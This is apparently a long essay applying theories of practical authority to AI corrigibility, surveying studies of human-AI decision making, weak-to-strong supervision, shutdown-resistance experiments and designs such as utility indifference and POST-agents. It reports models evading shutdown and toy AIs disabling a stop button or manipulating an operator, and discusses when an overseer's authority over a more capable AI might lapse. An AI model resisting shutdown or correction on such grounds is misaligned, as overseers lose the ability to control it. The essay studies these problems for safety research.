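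Governments restrict which drugs people may take, and most people are safer following the rules than judging each drug for themselves. *Against Deference to Authority* (Quigley, 2023) describes Raz's exception, a pharmacologist who knows so much about drugs that deferring to the law would not help her choose safe ones. If she had a rare illness and was considering an illegal drug to treat it, she could reasonably decide for herself. She should still defer to the law on subjects she knows less about.

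Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out the principles behind this:

- **Dependence thesis.** An authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. A drug ban should rest on people's reasons to stay healthy, for example, and not on a minister's shares in a rival product.
- **Normal justification thesis.** The normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the other would probably do better, by her own reasons, if she accepted the directives as binding than if she tried to follow those reasons directly.
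- **Independence condition.** The matter must be one on which it is better to act on the right reasons than to decide for oneself.
- **Pre-emption thesis.** A legitimate directive replaces some of the reasons for and against an action, so people should not weigh it alongside them.

The independence condition, which Raz restated in 2006, protects choices that people should make for themselves even if they make them badly. A careers adviser might pick a job that would suit Yusuf better than any he would pick himself, but that doesn't give her authority over his career.

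A directive differs from a request because it pre-empts other reasons. Adams, in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, gives the example of an employee whose colleague asks her to come to a meeting. The request is a reason to go, but her other work may outweigh it. If her boss orders her to go, her job requires her to go, however busy she is. Raz says that the order gives her an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. It wins "not by weight but by kind". It excludes only reasons within the boss's jurisdiction, so it would not stop her from rushing to hospital. She may also think what she likes about the meeting, provided she doesn't act on the reasons the order has replaced.

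The normal justification thesis compares two parties on a particular matter, so authority on this view is piecemeal. A government can have authority over one citizen but not another, or over the same citizen on one subject but not another. Suppose Leila is a pharmacologist, and these figures show how often she and her government judge various matters correctly.

| Matter | Leila | The government | Would she do better to defer? |
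|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of drugs | 97% | 90% | No |
| Safety of food additives | 88% | 90% | Yes, narrowly |
| Safety of bridges | 55% | 95% | Yes |

If Leila studied food chemistry and her score on additives rose to 92 per cent, the government would lose its authority over her there too, even though its own judgment had not got worse. The robot in the off-switch game stopped deferring at the same point, when it became less likely than the human to be wrong.

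The robot's decision depended on what it believed, whereas Raz thinks people's reasons are generally matters of fact. A quack who is sure he understands drugs better than the regulator does is still under its authority without knowing it.

### What a more competent person still has reason to obey

Either side of the road would do for driving, as long as everyone uses the same one, so Leila couldn't have worked out from her expertise which side to use before someone decided. McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, reports that Raz treats coordination as a standard case in which an authority does more than pass on expert opinion. Another such case is making a vague boundary definite. There may be no exact amount of alcohol at which driving becomes too dangerous, but drivers and police need a single limit.

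Quigley points out that coordination benefits everyone, whatever they know, but he doubts that it is enough for authority, because a tyrant can also coordinate people by punishing them harshly. Each person's reason for going along may have little to do with the authority. Leila, for example, should drive on the left if everyone else does, and if the government orders a change to the right and nobody obeys, she should stay on the left.

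An authority can also settle disputes. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, explains that Raz compares a directive to a court's verdict, which the parties may not reopen. Suppose Leila and her neighbour disagree about where to put a fence. A ruling ends the dispute only if both will follow it even when they think it is mistaken. Leila may read old maps better than the judge, but being right would not end the dispute, because her neighbour also thinks he is right.

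Judging every case afresh also takes time and leads to mistakes. Leila could investigate each packet of cold tablets before taking one, but for something so minor she would do better to follow the instructions. This reason to defer applies to experts too, but it weakens as judgment becomes quicker and more reliable.

Raz considers the objection that political authority needs a special bond between a government and its people, which consent or membership of a community might create. But as Kirby reads him, consent and respect for an authority can make it legitimate only when it already comes close to meeting the other conditions. If Leila had promised to obey the drug laws, her promise would not usually restore the government's authority over her on drugs.

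### Whether better results give anyone a right to command

The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that Raz's theory attributes authority to people who lack it. In his example, which McBride examines, Darwall would save more sensibly for retirement if he did whatever a financial expert told him. He has good reason to follow her instructions, but she has no right to his obedience, and he would not be failing in a duty to her if he ignored them.

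*Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (Darwall 2011) calls better compliance with one's own reasons the wrong kind of reason for thinking that someone has authority. A cash prize for believing a claim might make the belief worth having, but it isn't evidence that the claim is true. Similarly, the benefits of treating someone as an authority don't show that she is one. Darwall agrees with Raz that legitimate directives exclude other reasons, but thinks they do so because people are accountable to a real authority for obeying it.

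Raz replied in 2010 that the financial expert has no practical authority, but that she also fails his test for it. Before she speaks, she knows more than Darwall about which pension fund to choose. Once she names one and he believes her, he knows what she knows, so he gains nothing more by treating her words as an order. McBride draws two principles from this reply. An instruction has no authority if, after receiving it, the subject knows as much about the matter as the person who gave it. The subject must also be able to know that the other person already knew better, since otherwise he could not learn from the instruction.

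The same thing happens with each new question Darwall brings to the expert, so she never acquires general authority over his finances. Coordination is different, because a rule to drive on the left creates a reason to do so rather than reporting one that already existed.

This reply defends the theory against the counterexample, but it leaves a smaller role for authority. If a regulator bans a drug only because its experts think the drug is dangerous, an ordinary patient who trusts them will think so too. A warning would have served her just as well, so the regulator seems to have no more authority over her than the financial expert has over Darwall. The ban may still help coordinate doctors, chemists and courts.

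The reply also means that authority based on expertise can lapse without the subject becoming more competent than the expert. This applied to Rob, the hotel-booking assistant, when it could listen to Alice's answer, learn from it and then decide for itself.

Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, agrees with Darwall that superior knowledge is the wrong basis for authority. He rejects the normal justification thesis both as a reason for an individual to accept someone's authority and as a test of whether a state is legitimate. Raz partly allows for this objection since, as Placani notes, he accepts that his conditions are not always enough to make an authority legitimate and that other moral considerations may matter.

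If Himma is right, greater knowledge doesn't give anyone a right to command. Any such right an overseer has must therefore come from something other than her knowledge, and she wouldn't lose it just because an AI came to know more than she does.

Adams looks for the missing element in the relationship between the two people. When a stranger tells a smoker to stop smoking, the smoker may have every reason to stop and still object to being told, because the stranger has wrongly implied that he is entitled to the smoker's deference. Adams argues that it is often rational to defer to someone who has no standing to demand it.

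According to Adams, someone who gives an order claims to be superior in two ways: in knowing what the other person has reason to do, and in being the one who should decide. People can agree about the reasons and still disagree about who decides. Leila's expertise defeats the government's claim to know more about drugs, but it doesn't determine who should decide.

Deferring also makes people vulnerable. Kant's neighbours could plan their day around his daily walk without his knowing, and they would have been inconvenienced if he had stayed at home. A soldier who obeys an order to fight risks far more, and both he and his commander know that he is relying on her. Adams therefore requires more of an authority than Raz does, including that it be trustworthy and that the subject accept it.

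This account makes authority harder to establish, not easier to keep. Adams still holds, like Raz, that orders must rest on the subject's own reasons, and that someone who gives orders purely for her own benefit has no authority. An overseer who is no longer the better judge would need some other ground for her claim to decide. (Democratic standing might supply one.)

### Who decides when authority has lapsed

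A quack and a pharmacologist may be equally sure that the drug laws don't bind them. Under Raz's theory, only the pharmacologist is right, but both have to act on what they believe. Raz therefore added that an authority's legitimacy must be knowable to its subjects. They need to inquire only as much as the stakes warrant.

Placani doubts that people can meet even this condition. Her example is a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member might do better by acting as if the board were legitimate, but that doesn't give her grounds to believe that it is. A barrister can likewise act as if her client is innocent without believing it. The member also has to decide whether a well-run marina matters more than making her own decisions, and there may be no common scale for comparing the two. The idea of a well-run marina may even be too vague for her to tell whether the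 board's rules improve it.

Kirby asks whether people must believe an authority is legitimate before it can bind them, and finds support in Raz's work for both answers. If they must, people who obey are still relying on their own judgment, which Raz wants to preserve, but a government has no authority over people who wrongly doubt its legitimacy. If they need not believe it, the government can bind those people, but they are no longer following their own judgment when they obey.

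Both answers are unsatisfactory for an overseer. Suppose an AI wrongly believes that it judges some matter better than she does. If her authority depends on the AI believing that she judges better, its overconfidence releases it from the duty to obey her. If her authority doesn't depend on that belief, the AI still has the duty but doesn't know this and might not obey.

Quigley thinks the problem is more serious, because people cannot tell in advance where an authority's domain ends. Suppose a government reasonably bans travel between districts during a pandemic. A woman who lives beside a boundary has a sick relative a few streets away, on the other side, who isn't getting proper care. She is no expert in public health, but she knows something about her own case that the government could not have taken into account. Quigley calls this accidental expertise. Laws have to be simple enough for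 everyone to follow, so they will always leave out some facts that matter.

Non-experts can also notice an expert body's mistakes. In early 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised most people not to wear masks, while asking that masks be saved for medical staff. Zeynep Tufekci, an academic with no medical credentials, argued in the *New York Times* on 17 March that this advice was inconsistent and was better explained by worries about supply. The agency changed its advice in April.

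Raz's work contains several replies to such cases, one of which is that authority doesn't cover emergencies or violations of fundamental human rights. Quigley answers that recognising these can take as much expertise as the original decision. For example, a bomber pilot might have to judge whether the military gain from a raid justified the civilian deaths, a kind of question on which soldiers usually defer.

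Raz also distinguishes clear mistakes from significant ones. If people could disobey whenever a mistake was significant, they would have to examine every order for significant mistakes, and authority would save them no effort. But they can recognise a clear mistake without examining the reasoning behind the order. Quigley accepts this, but objects that many orders are merely suspicious. They are not obviously mistaken, yet a layperson is able to question them, and he thinks it is sensible to do so.

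### Exclusion or habit

One way to let people think without trusting themselves too much would be to have them give the authority's view extra weight, say 20 per cent. Raz rejected this because a person with no other relevant information would be as reliable as the authority whenever the extra weight made them agree with it, but as unreliable as before whenever they still disagreed. The same reasoning applied to Ines when she trusted her own judgment in some of her disagreements with the AI.

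Quigley replies that people often do have other information. He suggests that they might disobey only when they are, say, more than 75 per cent sure that an order is mistaken. For example, suppose an authority's orders are right 90 per cent of the time overall. In one case in ten, a subject has special knowledge of her circumstances and is right 98 per cent of the time, while the authority is right only half the time. In the other cases, she is right 70 per cent of the time and the authority about 94 per cent.

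If she always obeys, she will do the right thing in 90 per cent of cases. If she obeys except when she has special knowledge, and can tell when she has it, the figure rises to about 95 per cent. But if she also wrongly thinks she has special knowledge in more than about one in five of the ordinary cases, she would do better to obey every time.

Quigley's own proposal is a habit of obedience. Most people drive to work by the same route without thinking about it, but choose another if they hear of roadworks. Similarly, people can obey the law automatically until something unusual makes them think. They then consider all the reasons, excluding none, and can still defer if they find that they know too little to judge.

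This also avoids an odd result of Raz's view. Suppose an employee makes it a rule not to consider leaving work early, because weighing it up every day would be tiresome. Over lunch, she happens to discuss the rule and realises that today would be an excellent day to go. If the rule excludes her reasons for leaving, she has to stay, although she has already done the thinking the rule was supposed to spare her.

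Quigley's proposal relies on the subject's own judgment both to notice an unusual case and to decide what to do about it. This is attractive for people in a reasonably just society, because they share a rough sense of what is unusual and the fear of punishment restrains those who judge badly. But the faulty robot in Carey's shutdown game would find an order to shut down surprising, think it over, and conclude from its mistaken beliefs that it should carry on. An exclusionary reason would protect people from that mistake if the robot accepted the reason as binding.

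### An AI as ruler and as subject

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* applies the service conception to a superintelligent AI with authority over people. The paper argues that Raz's theory offers such an AI its most promising route to legitimacy, because people could look at its record, as they already do with central banks and public health authorities, without having to understand its reasoning.

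That works while the gap in ability is moderate. A vastly more capable AI might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it. It could also anticipate how people would measure its performance and influence the measurements. People would then need to check whether the measurements captured what they cared about, and perhaps only the AI could do that. So on Raz's theory, people could become unable to recognise a legitimate authority just when its advantage over them was greatest.

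The paper does not cover what the theory implies for an AI that is subject to people's authority, so any answer is an inference. It has to start from the AI's own reasons, because under the dependence thesis directives must rest on those. Suppose the AI at the waterworks has good reason to keep the town supplied with clean water and the staff safe. Ines then has authority over it on any matter where it would do these things better by following her orders than by using its own judgment. As with Leila, that authority would lapse one matter at a time, perhaps on pump settings first and on the staff's working habits much later.

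The need for coordination would remain a reason to defer for longer. If Ines announces that the pumps will stop at noon and a repair crew plans its day around that, the AI should stop them at noon even if 11 o'clock would originally have been better. Its knowledge of pumps gives it no reason to depart from a plan that others are relying on. But coordination requires only that someone set the time. If the AI could draw up better schedules and the crew would follow them, coordination would no longer be a reason for Ines to set them. Similarly, if another AI could settle a dispute between Ines and the AI more fairly than a human judge, the dispute would not have to go to a human.

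Saving the effort of judging each case would give the AI even less reason to defer. It may have evaluated an order before Ines has finished giving it, like the employee who has already thought about leaving early.

A less expert body can keep control of a more expert one, as legislatures do with central banks. Legislators generally know less about monetary policy than central bankers, but they can question the bank's leaders, choose their successors and change the bank's mandate. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* explains that this works because legislators, with help from economists on their staff, can still tell whether the bank is meeting its inflation target. If the bank's reasoning is obscure, they can still demand answers or replace its leaders. With a radically more capable AI, these checks would tend to fail together because they all depend on the overseers being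 able to evaluate what the AI has done.

The paper's closest historical parallel to a corrigible AI is the Roman dictator, to whom the Senate gave full power in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, ended the military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. He didn't need to believe the senators were better generals to do this, because his community expected him to give the power back and he would have faced consequences for keeping it. According to the paper, emergency powers tend to expand when such pressures weaken, and these pressures might not work on a superintelligent AI.

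## Measurements of weaker supervisors correcting stronger systems

Legislators can keep a central bank in check as long as they can tell how well it is doing. Experiments can measure how well people judge an AI's performance. In the most common kind of experiment, a person sees an AI's answer and then makes the final decision, much as the human in the off-switch game does after seeing what the robot proposes.

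### When people have the final say

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. A person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems tested. The researchers measured effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. A *g* of about 0.5 is a medium effect.

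On average, people did better with the AI's help than alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each of two tasks. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI's help. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust the AI.

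These figures fit the rule from the off-switch game, that a robot gains by deferring only if the human makes fewer mistakes than it would. The AI was wrong 27 per cent of the time on both tasks. With people deciding, the error rate was 31 per cent for the reviews and 10 per cent for the birds. An AI that cared only about accuracy would therefore let people decide about birds but not about reviews. (If one kind of mistake were much worse than the other, accuracy alone would not settle the matter.)

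Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. They collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than alone (effect size 0.53), but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). That loss is larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap. Combinations did better when people and AI worked on different parts of a task, though this may reflect other differences between the studies.

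### Catching an AI's mistakes

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) studied tasks closer to an overseer's job, such as recognising deceptive answers and unsafe plans. They collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions and used the most common answer among three people for each question. They chose questions that were difficult for AI, so Anthropic's Sonnet was only slightly more accurate than people, at 65.3 per cent compared with 62.5 per cent.

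Some people worked alone. Others saw three answers from Sonnet, or worked through smaller questions that Google's Gemini had written and often already answered. The table compares people's answers with those the AI gave by itself. The figures for people with help follow from the accuracy rates that Shi and colleagues report.

| AI and type of help | People right, AI wrong | AI right, people wrong | Effect of letting people decide |
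|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, no help | 12.7% | 15.5% | −2.8 points |
| Sonnet, three answers | 7.1% | 10.7% | −3.6 points |
| Gemini, no help | 13.2% | 14.2% | −1.0 points |
| Gemini, smaller questions | 8.0% | 6.9% | +1.1 points |

People without help corrected 37 per cent of Sonnet's mistakes, but those who saw its three answers corrected only 21 per cent. The drop for Gemini was similar. Ines, the waterworks engineer, had the same problem if she relied on the AI's own summary of its plan. But people who answered Gemini's smaller questions also changed fewer of its correct answers to wrong ones, so letting them decide became slightly worthwhile. The groups may have differed in other ways, so the help may not have caused these changes.

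People still knew things that the AI didn't. Someone who could always tell whether to trust Sonnet or the people working without help would have been right 78 per cent of the time. The researchers tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and types of help. Even the best selection rule for each was on average 0.3 points worse than relying on either Sonnet or the unaided people, whichever was better. An AI in this position has good reason to treat people's views as evidence, but no reliable way to tell when to defer to them.

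A second AI would not have fully replaced the people, because Sonnet and Gemini tended to get the same questions wrong. Each model's mistakes overlapped less with people's mistakes than with the other model's.

### Students that outgrow their supervisors

Researchers can also study a weak supervisor by using a small AI in place of the human. In an OpenAI project, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small language model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

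(student − supervisor) / (large model trained on correct answers − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60, the student 70 and the comparison model 80, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the comparison model. The largest students often recovered more than half the gap on 22 standard language tasks, but usually only about 10 per cent of it when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

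Students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, and in many cases agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. But larger students copied fewer of these mistakes, even though training rewarded them for matching every label. Burns and colleagues suggest that one model's mistakes may be hard for another to learn.

They got much better results on the language tasks by also rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, including when it disagreed with the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median share of the gap recovered rose from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. Smaller students did slightly worse with this method. As with the robot in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, overruling the supervisor helped when the student was good enough to recognise the supervisor's mistakes.

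A theoretical follow-up, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), proves that under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. It also warns that a student can train for too long and learn its teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues had observed this. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that point required knowing the correct answers.

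These student models did not decide whether to defer. They were not told who had labelled the examples or how reliable the labels were, and training changed them whether or not they would have accepted the correction. The experiments therefore measure how much a weak supervisor can teach a strong model, not how willing a strong model is to accept correction. Large models may also copy people's mistakes more easily than a small model's, because they learn from so much human writing.

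### Whether language models accept shutdown

Shutdown tests come closer to measuring that willingness. In Schlatter and colleagues' experiment with maths problems, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) usually avoided shutdown. According to Thorstad, a model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

A model counted as resisting only if it got round the shutdown, so a weaker model that tried and failed would have seemed obedient. The result therefore may not mean that deference falls as competence rises.

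Instructions also made a large difference. When the user told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its resistance to 2 per cent. The instructions changed neither the models' competence nor what they knew about their overseers' judgment, so relative competence can't explain the change.

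Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a modified version of the test and examines the models' written reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately 7 per cent of the time at first, and 84 per cent of the time when the user warned it that it must allow a shutdown. Whenever it failed to do so after the warning, it had written that it needed to finish its task or save its progress. Clearer instructions ended the resistance, as did ordering the shutdown after the model had finished its task. A critic replied in the comments that the model may still have seen the advantage of staying on, but cared more about following explicit instructions.

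In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models on more ordinary work. They took recordings of AI agents doing programming tasks, inserted one of six shutdown orders at various points, and gave each recording to a model to see what it would do next. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from its operator. The full design called for 63,000 tests.

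The models failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on bug-fixing tasks, 3.6 per cent on command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent in sessions recorded with real developers. The highest rate was 11.7 per cent, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at about 0.3 per cent or less in all three settings.

Without the signature check, Qwen's rate on the command-line tasks rose to 47.5 per cent and Fable 5's from 0 to 23 per cent. Who gives an order therefore affects how models respond. But some obey too readily. Without a way to check, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fake orders that the researchers had hidden in files and other data.

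An AI classified the reasons models gave for not stopping:

| Stated reason | Bug-fixing | Command-line | Developer sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order seems suspicious | 8% | 39% | 21% |
| The task comes first | 12% | 22% | 26% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14% | 5% | 8% |
| No reason given | 52% | 24% | 9% |
| Anything else | 14% | 10% | 36% |

None of these categories is an appeal to the model's own better judgment, but none of the classifier's eight questions covered whether the model claimed to know better than its operator. Any such claims would be counted under "the task comes first" or "anything else". A model can also put its task first because someone told it to finish, without believing that it is a better judge of whether to stop.

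In all three settings, models resisted least when the order stated that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use their changes. This fits the other evidence that models resist mostly to finish their work.

None of these experiments shows that a model resisted shutdown because it had lost its humility. The studies of people and AI working together measure what an AI would gain by deferring, but not whether it would defer. The shutdown experiments do test whether a model defers, without varying how reliable its overseer seems.

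### A test of humility

An experiment could isolate the effect of humility by keeping the task and the shutdown order the same and varying only what the model knows about its overseer's reliability. Suppose a coding agent's record shows that 10 per cent of the changes it makes on its own do more harm than good. While it is making a change, its operator sends a signed order to stop. The agent can also see how often the operator has misjudged such changes, and the experimenters vary that figure.

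| Operator's error rate | Chance that her order is right | Agent that defers only out of humility | Agent that simply obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68% | Stops | Stops |
| 20% | 31% | Carries on | Stops |
| 50% | 10% | Carries on | Stops |

These figures are based on the assumptions that stopping wrongly is as bad as carrying on wrongly and that she is equally likely to misjudge good and bad changes.

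If the agent resisted more as the operator's record got worse, it might still be treating the bad record as a hint to disobey. The experimenters could check this by varying the agent's record too. If 30 per cent of its changes had been harmful, a stop order from the operator who errs 20 per cent of the time would be right 63 per cent of the time, and a humble agent should go back to stopping. They could also ask the agent how likely the order is to be right. An agent that thought the order was probably wrong and stopped anyway would be deferring for some reason other than humility.

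The studies closest to this design test whether models change their answers. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four leading models questions they could answer correctly, along with a claim supporting a wrong answer. The researchers kept the question and the claim the same but varied how often the claim's source had supposedly been right before. The better the source's record, the more often the models adopted the wrong answer.

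Their work also suggests that making a model less inclined to flatter people could make it harder to correct. In one comparison, Anthropic's Opus 5 adopted 21 per cent of users' suggestions and its Sonnet 5 adopted 78 per cent. But when the suggestions came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 still accepted only 27 per cent, while Sonnet 5 accepted 98 per cent. Prompts telling models not to give in to users also made them less willing to accept answers from reliable sources.

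*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) varies the model's own competence. The more competent a model was at a question, the more reliable a source had to be to improve its answer. For all nine models tested, no rule based only on the source's reliability was the best guide to when to defer. This supports the third premise of the erosion argument, at least for factual questions, because an adviser who improves a weaker model's answers can make a stronger model's answers worse.

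*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested how well seven models decide whether to rely on a partner, check the partner's work or take over. Each of 36 pairs of cases varied the evidence about the partner or what determined the partner's performance, but kept the model's earlier actions the same. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice in both halves of every pair, and the other six models did so in 81 to 97 per cent of pairs. In a separate set of cases, those six often made checks that weren't worthwhile. Of 108 unnecessary checks, 61 would have been useless even if they had been free. These models were asking for information after it had stopped being valuable, the opposite of what the erosion argument predicts. But the partners had no authority over the models and could not shut them down.

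Models may also follow people for reasons unrelated to how often those people have been right. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), four models received conflicting advice from a human expert and another language model. They seldom changed their answers, but when they did, they sided with the human 81 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the set of questions. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) reports that models gave more weight to an answer as the endorser's stated expertise rose, for example from medical student to qualified physician, even when the answer was wrong.

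In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved towards a suggested answer even after being told that the source of the suggestion was right 0 per cent of the time. Humility can't explain this, because a suggestion from a source that is always wrong is a reason to choose a different answer. Some of what looks like humility in current models may therefore be a habit of following suggestions, which could persist after people stop being the better judges.

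## Designs that build acceptance of correction into the AI's preferences

A habit of following suggestions would be a poor basis for oversight, since an AI might follow a stranger's bad suggestion as readily as its overseer's correction. But the habit is some evidence that an AI could accept correction without believing that people know better. Several researchers have tried to design an AI that does so reliably. If any of them has succeeded, the sixth premise of the erosion argument is false, because the AI would have a reason other than humility to defer.

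Suppose the AI at the waterworks is about to reprogram the pumps. It is certain that doing so is worth 100 units and that stopping is worth nothing. There is an even chance that Ines, the engineer, will press a stop button. The AI could disable the button first, but this would take time worth 1 unit. If it only maximises expected value, it disables the button, because leaving the button alone is worth 50 units and disabling it is worth 99. Humility doesn't restrain the AI, because it is certain of the plan's value and has nothing to learn from Ines.

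One simple remedy that *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) rejects is to penalise the AI for deceiving people or blocking its shutdown button. An AI that stood to gain from influencing people would look for ways to do so that the penalty's definition of deception didn't cover. The paper compares adding the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

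The other remedy is to make the AI uncertain about its utility function. The paper's example is an AI that tries to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction but doesn't know what produces it. It would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist if people tried to switch it off to stop it from drugging them.

### Compensation for shutting down

Soares and his co-authors then consider an AI that pursues its normal goal unless someone presses the button, in which case it gets a fixed reward for shutting down. The table shows what Ines's AI would do with three shutdown rewards, if it loses 1 unit by causing or preventing a button press.

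| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Disable the button | Get Ines to press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | **95** | 99 | 89 |
| 100 | **100** | 99 | 99 |
| 110 | **105** | 99 | 109 |

With a reward of 90, the AI disables the button. With a reward of 110, it gets Ines to press it. Soares and colleagues prove that an AI will give something up to prevent a press if the reward is low enough, and to cause one if the reward is high enough. Too high a reward could be very dangerous, because an AI that couldn't reach its own button might do something harmful to make its programmers press it.

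Utility indifference, a method Armstrong developed, makes the AI's reward for being stopped equal to what it would have gained by carrying on. An indifferent AI loses nothing by letting Ines press the button, even if it is certain she is wrong, so its reason for leaving the button alone doesn't depend on her being a good judge.

But the compensation has to rise with the AI's abilities. If the AI found a plan worth 300 and the compensation stayed at 100, leaving the button alone would be worth 200 and disabling it would be worth 299. The programmers wouldn't have to predict such improvements if they based the compensation on the AI's own expectations. Those expectations wouldn't need to be accurate, as long as the same figure applied whether or not Ines pressed the button.

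Arbital's *Utility indifference* sets a higher standard, in which the AI also wants to keep the button working, even if it can modify itself. Indifference alone doesn't achieve this, because an indifferent AI would have no reason to repair a broken button if the repair took any effort. Carey's shutdown game showed that such an AI will also bypass the button for even a trivial gain.

### No preference about when to stop

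Compensation also has to be fairly exact. In the example, the AI leaves the button alone only if the reward is between 98 and 102. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems suggesting that this difficulty is widespread. Under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause a press. An agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence the button later.

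Thornley's proposed solution relies on the difference between indifference and a gap in your preferences. If you are indifferent between two holidays, a £1 discount on one makes you prefer it. But if you can't choose because one is restful and the other exciting, a £1 discount on one probably won't make you prefer it.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes giving an AI a gap like this between any two futures in which it shuts down at different times. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is the AI's whole sequence of situations and actions until shutdown. The AI can prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, which lets it be useful. When it chooses between trajectories of different lengths, it picks at random, and improving either one doesn't change this.

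Together with some other conditions, this implies that the AI maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It acts roughly like a person who is certain she can't affect when she will die. Suppose Ines's AI has already earned 10 units, so it will end with 10 if she stops it and 110 if it finishes the plan.

| What the AI does | Result if it stops early | Result if it finishes |
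|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 10 | 110 |
| Disables the button | 9 | 109 |

Disabling the button makes the AI 1 unit worse off at either trajectory length. The only benefit of disabling it is to make the longer trajectory more likely, which the AI ignores. The AI would therefore leave the button alone even if finishing were worth a million units. This doesn't require the AI to have good goals, since the same reasoning applies to one that only wants to make paperclips.

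To train an AI this way, developers reduce its reward when it repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length, and prevent it from remembering which lengths it chose before. Its best strategy is then to choose lengths at random. *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a 2026 paper by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, extends this work to language models. In simple grid worlds, their agents learned to be almost completely neutral about length while collecting nearly as many coins as possible for each length.

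One worry is that an AI with gaps in its preferences could accept a series of trades and end up paying for something it could have had for free. It might then fill in the gaps to protect itself. Thornley replies that the AI can avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers think sticking to the plan is irrational, but the design only requires that an AI be able to do it.

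Neutrality can also make an AI less useful. Thorstad describes a grid world in which an agent has two moves but can get three more by pressing a button. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects two coins, while a neutral agent often collects only the one coin it can reach without pressing it. The neutral agent would be no more likely to press the button if the extra moves let it reach a thousand coins. Thorstad calls this loss of performance a safety tax, and questions whether developers should accept it without better evidence that shutdown is a serious problem.

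Hudson objects that an AI of this kind treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown order as if survival were guaranteed. Suppose Ines has pressed the button, and the AI has a one-in-a-million chance of staying on. It can use its last minute to make the pumps safe, which is worth 10 whatever happens, or to start a new job, which is worth 100 if it stays on and nothing if it doesn't. If it gives equal weight to being shut down and staying on, the new job scores 50 and the pumps score 10, so it starts the job.

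The design also covers only shutdown. Suppose Ines tells the AI to switch to a different plan whose trajectory has the same length. An AI that is certain its own plan is worth 100 more has a reason to ignore her. She could still shut it down and replace it. Thornley describes the proposal as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to give AI the right goals or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown.

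A POST-agent has the advantage of not needing to understand what counts as resisting shutdown. An AI can stay on by manipulating its user or by doing its job well. Only manipulation counts as resistance, and telling the two apart requires an understanding of what people want. But someone still has to define when a POST-agent's trajectory ends. An agent that builds a successor to carry on its work after it shuts down hasn't really accepted shutdown.

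### Credit for the plan in advance

Hudson's corrigibility transformation covers changes to an AI's goal as well as shutdown. It starts with almost any goal and changes how the AI earns its reward:

- The AI can refuse any correction for free, so it has no reason to pay to prevent one.
- As soon as it chooses an action, it receives the value it would expect from that action under its original goal if it refused all corrections.
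- It receives a small bonus, δ, if it chooses to accept corrections.

For an action *a*, the reward is therefore:

reward = Q(*a*, refusing corrections) + δ if the AI accepts corrections

Here Q is the expected value under the original goal. With a bonus of 0.1, Ines's AI has these options:

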